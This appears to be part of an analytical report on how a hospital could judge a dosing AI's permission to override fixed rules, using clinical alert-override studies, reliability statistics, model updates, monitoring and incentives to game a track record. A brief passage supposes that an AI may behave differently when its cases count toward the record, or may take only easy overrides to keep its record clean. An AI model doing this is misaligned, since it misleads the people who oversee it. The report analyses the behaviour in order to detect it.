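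But some of the overriding is habit. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, of which staff overrode 98.9%. Fewer than 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. These figures explain a high override rate, but the rate was still 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital said they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

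### How many overrides were sound

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The results varied widely even for one type of alert:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
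|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Part of this spread probably comes from differences in the alerts, since clinicians at a hospital that shows many trivial ones will be right to override many of them. Each research team also wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

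Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides of alerts for likely serious injury. They took eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so their results may not be typical. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but many of these were appropriate only if the doctor then did something else, such as ordering a blood test. When doctors had promised to monitor the patient, they did so only 35.5% of the time, according to the records. Overall, Slight and colleagues found support in the records for the doctor's stated reason or plan in 214 of the 496 overrides (43%).

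The dosing AI could have the same problem. Keeping the drip running may be reasonable if a nurse draws a second blood sample within the hour but dangerous otherwise, so the hospital should judge the override and the follow-up together.

The best evidence on harm comes from intensive care. Wong, Amato and colleagues followed 2,448 overrides in six units at a Boston hospital (*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, 2018). Two reviewers judged 81.6% of them appropriate. There were 2.74 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an event were about six times as high with an inappropriate override.

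These rates imply about 55 events after some 2,000 appropriate overrides, and about 74 after some 450 inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides were therefore less than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the events. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because a reviewer who considers a drug dangerous for a patient is likely to call the override inappropriate and may also be quicker to record potential harm. The study also can't show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the alerts.

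Still, it shows why the share of appropriate overrides is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the same doctors had also dismissed another 2,448 alerts that were obviously trivial. Their share of appropriate overrides would have risen from 82% to 91%, but all 74 events would still have happened. An AI could improve its record the same way by making many easy overrides.

The Seoul study is an even clearer case. Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, yet the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. A program that dismissed every alert unread would have been right in 354 of the 382 cases, or 92.7%, and would have missed all 28. A hospital should therefore ask how an AI does on the cases where the rule was right, and count those separately. (Park and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate, so the small difference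 between 92.4% and 92.7% means nothing.)

### AI that filters the alerts

Machine-learning filters are the closest working example of an AI that overrides fixed rules, because they suppress alerts that the rules would otherwise trigger.

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten hospital studies of AI that filtered, replaced or added to medication alerts. Five measured the number of alerts, which fell by 14% to 90%. Only two of the systems were in real use, and none of the ten had been tested outside the hospitals that supplied its data.

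The systems that reduced alerts also missed some prescribing problems. One of the two systems in use cut alerts for children at a Korean hospital from 1,613 a month to 158, but its model missed 19% of prescription errors in testing. A French system missed 26% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's attention, compared with 31% for the conventional software. None of the French system's misses was life-threatening, but the test covered only 412 patients, so by the rule of three, such misses could still affect up to about 1 patient in 140.

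The other system in use was MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It ran in shadow mode for several months before doctors in one department began to see its alerts. MedAware produced alerts for 0.4% of prescriptions, down from 37.1% under the hospital's old rules. Of its alerts, 85% were clinically relevant, up from 16%, and 43% led to a change in treatment, up from 5.3%. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes this as more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

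MedAware's advantage appears to hold only per alert. By these figures, the old rules led to about 20 changes per 1,000 prescriptions and MedAware to about two. Some of the 18 extra changes may have been trivial, and doctors may respond better when they see fewer alerts. But a hospital that switched off the old rules because of MedAware's higher hit rate could lose many useful warnings. Graafsma and colleagues classify MedAware as an addition to the ordinary alerts. Using it that way avoids this loss but leaves doctors with the old false alarms.

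A Canadian study in the same review compared existing rules with a module that learned from past cases, to see how well each caught inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. The rules caught 94% and the module only 31%. Together they caught 96%, because the module found five prescriptions that the rules had missed. The module would have been a poor replacement for the rules but was a useful supplement, although adding it produced more false alarms.

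Some AI filters now suppress alerts before a clinician sees them. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) reports on 445 patients with heart monitors under the skin. After clinics switched on an AI filter, it suppressed 1,007 of 3,516 alerts. The number of alerts that clinicians reviewed fell by 1,752, so the AI accounts for only part of the drop. These figures measure workload. To estimate how many of the 1,007 mattered, a clinic would have to review a sample of them, because clinicians can't report a wrongly suppressed alert they never saw.

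A good record at one hospital may also be a poor predictor of performance at the next. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes software for pharmacists that combines rules with a learned model. Pharmacists found 86.4% of its 88 alerts useful at the first hospital but only 26.5% of 310 at a second, even though nearly all the alerts there were technically correct.

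### Learning from what doctors ignored

To train an alert filter, developers need many labeled past alerts. The easiest label to collect is whether the doctor accepted or dismissed the alert, because the software records it automatically. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020) used such labels for 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital, and its neural network predicted the doctors' responses with 89% accuracy.

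A filter trained on doctors' responses to alerts also learns their mistakes. If it perfectly predicted the overrides in Wong and colleagues' intensive care units, it would hide all 2,448 alerts, including the roughly 450 that the doctors should have heeded, and none of these would count as errors by its own measure. Masud and colleagues warn that training on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions for this reason. The filter also removes the evidence that could correct it, because doctors can't start heeding an alert that no longer appears.

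The labels in an override log may not record what doctors did. Park and colleagues found that doctors often cancelled an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log counted these alerts as accepted. When reviewers read the charts, the number of overrides in their sample rose from 200 to 355. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7% were clinically relevant, compared with 7.7% of those logged as accepted, so a filter trained on these labels would have learned almost nothing about which alerts mattered.

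A strict limit on misses doesn't solve this. One American team in Graafsma and colleagues' review had data on 3.5 million alerts from one year. It required its filter to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users had acted on, and the best model could still hide 54% of all alerts. That limit would still let the filter hide about 3,000 alerts a year that someone would have acted on. More importantly, the filter could hide every alert that users had wrongly ignored and still meet the limit.

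Acceptance is also a doubtful measure once a system is in use. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied a Taiwanese system that flags a drug when no diagnosis in the chart explains it. It flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its alerts. Monthly acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year, but the number of doctors using the system grew from 17 to 44, so the later users may have been less keen on it. Doctors typically accepted an alert by adding the suggested diagnosis to the chart, which can correct the record without changing what the patient takes.

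A better label would be a later fact that doesn't depend on the doctor's habits. In Masud and colleagues' data, 52% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received since the hospital recorded the allergy. If the patient didn't react, the alert was probably false, whatever the doctor clicked. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use this to suppress many alerts, but they assumed, without checking, that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. They also note that some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated them before.

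Another option is to have the AI propose rule changes for people to check. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a model of nearly 3 million alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC). One of the model's suggestions was that doctors were unlikely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a hospice patient. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians' advice supported another 20. These 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

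That is far less than 54%, although the two hospitals' alerts differed and some of the remaining suggestions may have been good too. This model also learned from doctors' responses, but a person can reject a suggestion that only reflects a bad habit. The reviewers still need to consider more than how often doctors ignore an alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, questioned whether several of the reasons for switching such alerts off were safe.

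### A language-model assistant in Kenya

Language models can read the whole chart, including the free text that older systems can't use. So far, researchers have mostly tested them as assistants. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), a pharmacist working with a model did better than either alone on 91 invented prescribing errors, though the pair's accuracy was only 61%. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), pharmacists missed 45% of inappropriate prescriptions when working alone and 2% with a model's help. But they accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms, so a human check catches only some of an AI's mistakes.

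Two studies at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, provide evidence from real patients. The clinics are run by the company Penda Health, and most of their staff are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-4o read their notes and commented on the diagnosis and treatment.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), usually the wrong drug or a failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

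The clinicians did not reliably distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice. They followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 records, and harmful advice entered the final notes in 67. In another 362 records, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model. If the clinics had followed all of the advice automatically, they would have acted on 48 more pieces of harmful advice and might have corrected up to 362 more risky plans.

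This doesn't mean the clinics should remove the clinicians. One fatal recommendation could outweigh many small corrections, and the reviewers judged notes, with no comparison group. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues checked those 37 cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. This may explain part of the 58%, since a clinician who kept to the original plan would appear to have followed the model's bad advice.

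The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of a newer version, which commented automatically and marked its concerns green, yellow or red. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use the system and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. It counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

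Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, which can cause such a reversal. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. If failures were more common there, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was.

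The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the interval just excludes an effect that large. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the AI probably didn't make ordinary care much worse and may have given a modest benefit or none. Reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better, which shows that a process can improve without a clear effect on patients within two weeks.

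The trial provides much less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled their odds. An independent review attributed none of them to the AI. Even if that is correct, by the rule of three, the AI could still cause serious harm in up to about 1 in 1,560 patients, more than six times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 in the dosing example. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

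The clinical officers also made every decision. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A hospital therefore can't count the 4,693 patients as 4,693 overrides by the AI. It would need results from a system that acts without prior approval, as in Utah's autonomous prescribing pilots, to build a record of overrides.

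## When past cases stop counting

Any record the dosing AI builds up of overrides made without prior approval will lose value if the hospital's patients change or the developer changes the AI. Much of what people call a track record may also have nothing to do with overrides.

### A million decisions, of which 40 matter

Say the AI has agreed with the table in a million routine decisions and overridden it in 2,000 others. In 40 of those overrides, it kept the drip running because it judged a blood sample worthless. Nothing has gone wrong in any of these cases.

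| Cases counted | Clean cases | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,002,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| All overrides | 2,000 | About 1 in 670 |
| Overrides for a suspect sample | 40 | About 7% |

When the AI agrees with the table, the pump does what it would have done without the AI. The million routine decisions show that the table works and that the software runs reliably, but they provide almost no evidence about how well the AI does when it departs from the table. The hospital has only 40 cases for judging whether it can trust the AI with suspect samples.

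Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 such overrides. At the same mix, that means 15,000 overrides in total, or ten months. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 82 years at one hospital, or five months at 200 hospitals that pool their records.

If the hospital kept dividing cases, each patient would end up in a class of one, because every patient is unique. It could reasonably group overrides by the AI's reason for them, since overrides made for the same reason will tend to fail in the same way. The hospital should set these groups before it looks at outcomes. Otherwise someone can always put a death that counts against the AI in a class of its own and call the rest of the record clean.

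### When the mix of patients changes

If the same kinds of patient arrive in different proportions, the hospital can re-weight its old cases, much as off-policy evaluation re-weights old decisions:

weight = (share of this kind of case in future) / (share of this kind in the record)

Uneven weights make a record less informative, because a few cases end up standing in for many. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

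effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the record has 1,000 clean overrides, 950 for patients with healthy kidneys and 50 for patients with failing kidneys. The hospital then opens a kidney ward, and half of the hospital's future cases will involve failing kidneys. Each healthy-kidney case gets a weight of 0.53 and each failing-kidney case a weight of 10. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 190.

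Even 190 is too high when the record is clean. The formula measures how much a weighted average would vary by chance, but the hospital needs to know how high the new failure rate could be. Fifty clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of 5.8% among patients with failing kidneys. These patients will be half of the total, so the overall rate could be 2.9%, about the same bound that 100 clean cases would give. For a clean record, it is safer to divide the number of cases by the largest weight, which also gives 100.

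Weighting past cases can't account for conditions missing from the record, because a condition with no past cases would need an infinite weight. If 2% of future patients will be children and the AI has never treated a child, every one of those children could come to harm, so the record can't rule out an overall harm rate of 2%. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

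Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a rough way to estimate how much a record is missing. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 20 reasons for an override have each come up once in 2,000 overrides, about 1% of the next overrides will have a reason that is new to the hospital. This works only while the mix of cases stays the same, so it can't account for the arrival of a new group of patients, such as children.

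### Carrying a record into an easier setting

When there are good grounds for thinking that a new setting is no harder than the old one, assessors in practice tend either to reuse the whole record or to discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to give the record partial credit.

In one example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter without a failure and will next drive there in summer. The goal is to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short stretch of driving. For each season separately, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Weather and traffic data can support this second belief. In the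 example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones.

As before, the method reports the lowest confidence in the car's summer driving that these beliefs allow. The remaining 10% of doubt matters a great deal because, in the worst case, all of it is assigned to the possibility that the car is flawless in winter and bad in summer, which no number of clean winter scenarios can rule out.

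As a result, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. Either set would raise the assessor's confidence from 80% to about 82%. By the formula for a single setting, reaching 95% with no winter record would take about 1,700 clean summer scenarios. The winter driving therefore shortens the test by roughly 7%, and further winter driving adds less and less.

That gives past cases little weight, but such caution seems about right here. The 90% is based on hazards that someone has thought to count, and summer may bring others, such as more children playing in the street. Engineers made this kind of mistake when they reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which tracks a rocket's motion, on Ariane 5. They believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. The first Ariane 5 exploded shortly after launch in 1996.

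### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers the opposite case, in which a new system replaces the old one in the same setting.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case average failure rate for the new system is 11%, because the assessor's doubt allows for a system that always fails. With ten failure-free tests, this falls to 0.5%, and with 1,000 it falls close to 0.1%. No number of tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs allow for both systems failing on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. To get a lower figure,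 the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than that.

Their most surprising result concerns an assessor who is *certain* that the new system is no worse than the old one. For this assessor, it is optimistic to give the new system the same spread of possible failure rates as the old one and then update on its tests, even though this seems cautious. If the old system might have been terrible, the new one might be only fairly bad, which is harder to catch because a fairly bad system can pass thousands of tests, while a terrible one would soon fail.

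In one example, the old system's average failure rate was about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, the supposedly cautious method gives the new system a failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, but the true worst case is about 1 in 38,000, roughly three times as high.

A little doubt is also expensive. With 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, it took 100,000 clean tests to support a claim that would take about 40,000 in an ordinary calculation at 99% confidence, which ignores the old system altogether. With complete certainty, it took 100,000 where the ordinary calculation needs 175,000. (The two methods measure slightly different things, so the comparison is rough.)

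Littlewood and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to be strongly confident that a new version of a system is no worse than the old one when the only change is an added safety check. A hospital would have much less reason for that confidence if the new version of its dosing AI were a newly trained model. Such a model may make better decisions on average and still be worse with suspect samples, so the hospital would have to defend the claim of "no worse" for each important class of cases.

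### What the rules say about updates

IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, allows a company to rely on a component's history if the component is "proven in use". According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the user needs records of hours in use and firmware revisions, failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable. Omron, which makes industrial controls, adds that if the conditions of use differ in any way, analysis and testing must show that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

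For a system that may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands, an annex to the standard suggests a history of 30,000 demands without a failure, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three applied to the stricter figure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Ladkin had also helped to draft new conditions for software. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) quotes a message in which he explained that the relevant statistical properties of the future use must be identical to those of the recorded past use. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.

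The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The final vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The standard's publisher, the IEC (2026), says the new edition rewrites the annex on "proven in use". It also lists new requirements in the software part for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken what worked before, and separate guidance there on data-driven systems.

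In the US, by contrast, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since 2022 let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. If the developer follows the plan, it can later make the changes described there without a new application. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law also guards against gradual drift. When a developer seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

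### Models that change every few months

If the developer replaces the dosing AI every four months, each version makes about 6,000 overrides at one hospital. Even if there are no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 1 in 2,000 overrides, five times the ceiling. Under a strict reading of "proven in use", no version would ever qualify at that hospital. Two hundred hospitals could together collect enough cases in a few days, but that would be too short to reveal faults that take months to appear.

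A change control plan avoids this problem by relying on tests agreed in advance rather than a new operating record for each version. It suits changes that a developer can specify, such as retraining on another year of charts or supporting a new pump. It probably couldn't cover a switch to a new general-purpose model, since nobody can list what will be different. The tests would also need to include enough suspect samples, which are scarce for the same reason as before.

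The hospital can keep part of the old record by running the new version on the same charts. Suppose the old version made 30,000 clean overrides, and the new version would have done the same in 29,940 of them. Those outcomes still count, because the same action on the same patient would have had the same result. For the other 60, the record provides no evidence of how the new version's choices would have turned out.

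These disagreements make up 1 in 500 overrides, so a death rate of 5% among them would be enough to reach the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Ruling that out takes about 60 clean cases of the same kind. They occur once every ten days, so collecting 60 would take 20 months, as long as starting again. Replay therefore saves time only if pharmacists can judge the disagreements in some other way, for example from a second blood sample. The hospital should also replay cases in which the old version followed the table, since the new one might override the table in some of them.

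All of this assumes that the hospital knows when the AI has changed. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could update it overnight, and a rewritten instruction or a new chart format can alter the AI's behaviour even when the model stays the same. The contract should require notice of each of these changes.

### Monitors, and how long they take

Some changes come without notice, so the hospital also needs monitors. The quickest ones track incoming cases, because they don't need to wait for outcomes. Suppose patients with failing kidneys normally make up 5% of overrides, which is 17 or 18 in a week of 350, and the hospital investigates any week with 30 or more such patients. It would get a false alarm about once in six years. If the share doubled, there would be about a five-in-six chance of an alarm in the first full week.

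The same test takes much longer for rare classes. A class that makes up 1 in 1,000 overrides takes almost a year to produce 17 or 18 cases, so the test would need about a year to detect that the class had doubled.

Monitoring the cases also fails when the same test result comes to mean something different. If the laboratory switches to a chemical that reacts more strongly to the blood thinner, a clotting result that used to be alarming may now be normal. The mix of patients hasn't changed, and if the results shift only slightly, the charts may look normal. The hospital then has to rely on outcomes. Suppose the rate of serious bleeds and clots after an override doubles from 2% to 4%. A test of the same strength would need 875 overrides to detect the change, which would take 17 to 18 days, plus two days for the last outcomes to come in. By then, about 17 more patients than usual would have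 had a serious bleed or clot.

Hospitals usually know in advance about a new laboratory method, a new ward or a software update, so it makes sense to review the AI's permission straight away, without waiting for an alarm.

### Waymo on the freeway

California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 shows that a long record may count for little in unusual conditions. Waymo drove its 271 million miles on city streets, and a freeway lane closed for construction is a rare and separate kind of case.

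Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones. Its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. The day after the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the ban on 11 November. Waymo's own pause then covered all five areas where it had allowed its cars on freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

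Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which may well be true per mile. But the number of closures the cars met is a more relevant denominator, and Waymo's crash statistics don't include it. Fifteen incursions would be a failure rate of 0.15% if the cars had met 10,000 closures, and 15% if they had met 100.

Potter reports that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More miles on ordinary roads wouldn't help with that. By the rule of three, about 300 closures handled correctly in a row would put the failure rate below 1%. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of these cases without passengers. It could stage others, though a staged closure may be easier to recognise than a real one.

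The ban covered all freeway driving, although the fault involved only a few kinds of hazard, because anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway. A ban on entering closures would be useless, because the cars were failing to recognise or respect closures. The hospital would face the same difficulty if the AI began to misjudge suspect blood samples. It couldn't just tell the AI to leave those cases alone, and might have to withdraw permission to override for every patient with an abnormal clotting result, losing many good overrides along with the bad ones.

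## How a track record can be gamed

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to make the record look better than it should. But the developer of the dosing AI earns money if the hospital grants permission, and it usually knows the AI's weaknesses better than the hospital does. The AI may also behave differently when its cases count toward the record.

### Flattering a record without falsifying it

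One AI described earlier causes deaths only among the 5% of patients with failing kidneys, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 of those patients. In 30,000 ordinary overrides, it would treat about 1,500 of them and have only a 22% chance of causing no deaths. But if the developer sets the AI to hand these patients to a pharmacist during the trial, its record will show no deaths. This is fine if the hospital then permits overrides only for patients with healthy kidneys. The record is misleading if the permission covers all patients, or if a later update makes the AI hand over fewer cases.

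The developer can also argue for a narrow definition of failure. Suppose the AI causes one death per 5,000 overrides, twice the ceiling. Its chance of making 30,000 overrides without a death is about 0.25%. Now suppose the contract counts only deaths that occur within a day and that a panel chosen by the developer blames on the drip. If only a third of the deaths meet this test, the chance of a clean record rises to 14%. Such definitions can sound reasonable, since patients on blood thinners also die of other causes. The hospital should therefore fix the definition before the trial, and the people who judge each death shouldn't know whether the AI or the table set the rate.

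A developer with many versions can test them all and report only the best. If 14 versions each have a death rate exactly at the ceiling, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the versions, so each version needs about 56,000 clean overrides to pass instead of 30,000.

Whether the hospital should insist on this depends partly on what each attempt costs. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, show that the full correction is right when research costs the same however many hypotheses are tested, and that no correction is needed when costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses. A developer that replays old charts through 14 versions pays little more than it would for one, so its results need nearly the full correction. Results from 14 separate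 trials on the wards need less, because each trial adds to the cost. But this argument assumes that developers make extra attempts only when they are worth the cost. Some will make them anyway out of optimism, so the hospital should still ask how many versions failed.

### What surgeons did when their results were published

The best evidence that people choose easier cases when their results are public comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November.

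*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country, using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients had been by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. After the report cards appeared, this measure fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in the two states, relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients. Surgeons can usually choose whom to accept for a bypass, but a heart attack patient generally goes to the nearest hospital as an emergency, so the difference suggests that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients.

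More heart attack patients had bypass surgery after the change, but all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients did slightly better. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. The sicker patients' death rate also rose by 0.82 points under one way of dating the change, though there was no significant effect under another. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

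If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which concluded that New York's report cards greatly improved care, looked only at patients who had the surgery. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

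Only two states, New York and Pennsylvania, had report cards of this kind, so something else that changed there at the same time could explain part of the result. But the harm to sicker patients remained when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with nearby ones. The study also covers only the first few years. The report cards did some good by making sicker heart attack patients more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals.

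Surgeons could still benefit from selecting patients even though the published death rates were adjusted for illness. One reason is that a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the database records. Another is that almost everyone does well on easy cases, so a weak surgeon who sticks to them is hard to spot. The same is true of AIs. Suppose a good AI causes one death per 100,000 overrides on easy patients and a mediocre one causes two. Over 30,000 easy cases, the good AI has a 74% chance of a clean record, meaning no deaths, and the mediocre one has a 55% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. Now suppose their rates on hard patients are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Only 3,000 hard cases would distinguish them far better, because the good AI would still have a 74% chance of a clean record and the mediocre one would have a 0.25% chance.

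A hospital can detect selection by tracking every patient who might have had an override. In the dosing example, that means every patient with an abnormal clotting result, including those the AI handed to a pharmacist. This would also catch unintended selection. If the developer trains the AI to keep its record clean, the AI may learn to override the table only in easy cases, and its missed overrides will rise.

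### When bluffing pays

A developer may know that its AI isn't good enough and apply anyway, hoping to pass by luck. Economists study this as a problem between a principal, who grants permission, and an agent, who wants it. (The agent here is the company, not the software.)

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a drug trial that costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of approving an ineffective drug and an 80% chance of approving an effective one. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs in trials for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test works as designed.

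Now suppose a group of 50 hospitals is considering the dosing AI. The trial costs the developer $1 million, and each hospital that adopts the AI is worth another $1 million to it. Approval is therefore worth 50 times the cost of trying. At a 5% false-approval rate, a developer with a bad AI can expect $2.5 million for every $1 million it spends. Bluffing stops paying only when

false-approval rate ≤ cost of trying / profit from approval

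which here is 1/50, or 2%. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived this limit as a reason for using significance tests at all. A regulator who only wanted to choose the better option on the evidence would accept anything that looked slightly better than the status quo. But it is easy to produce thousands of bad ideas, and a test that lenient would attract them.

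A stricter threshold requires only a somewhat longer record. To show a death rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospitals need about 30,000 clean overrides at a 5% threshold and about 39,000 at 2%. Each tenfold increase in the profit from approval adds about 23,000 overrides. The longer trial also costs the developer more, which makes bluffing less attractive.

For many drugs, the conventional threshold is already strict enough. In a later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov put the right threshold at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final stage of drug testing, which corresponds to a profit of less than seven times the cost. But companies have more to gain from bluffing when a drug is unusually profitable, and Bates and colleagues argue that companies could exploit some FDA pathways for very profitable types of drug. The problem could be worse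 with software, because a developer can supply another 1,000 hospitals at little extra cost.

### Developers who are only hopeful

The limit deters developers who know that their AI is bad, but it is much less effective at deterring those who only suspect it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI is good, and a good AI would pass 80% of the time. At the 2% limit, applying costs $1 million and returns $1.39 million on average, so the developer applies. If all applicants were like this, about 71% of the approved AIs would be bad.

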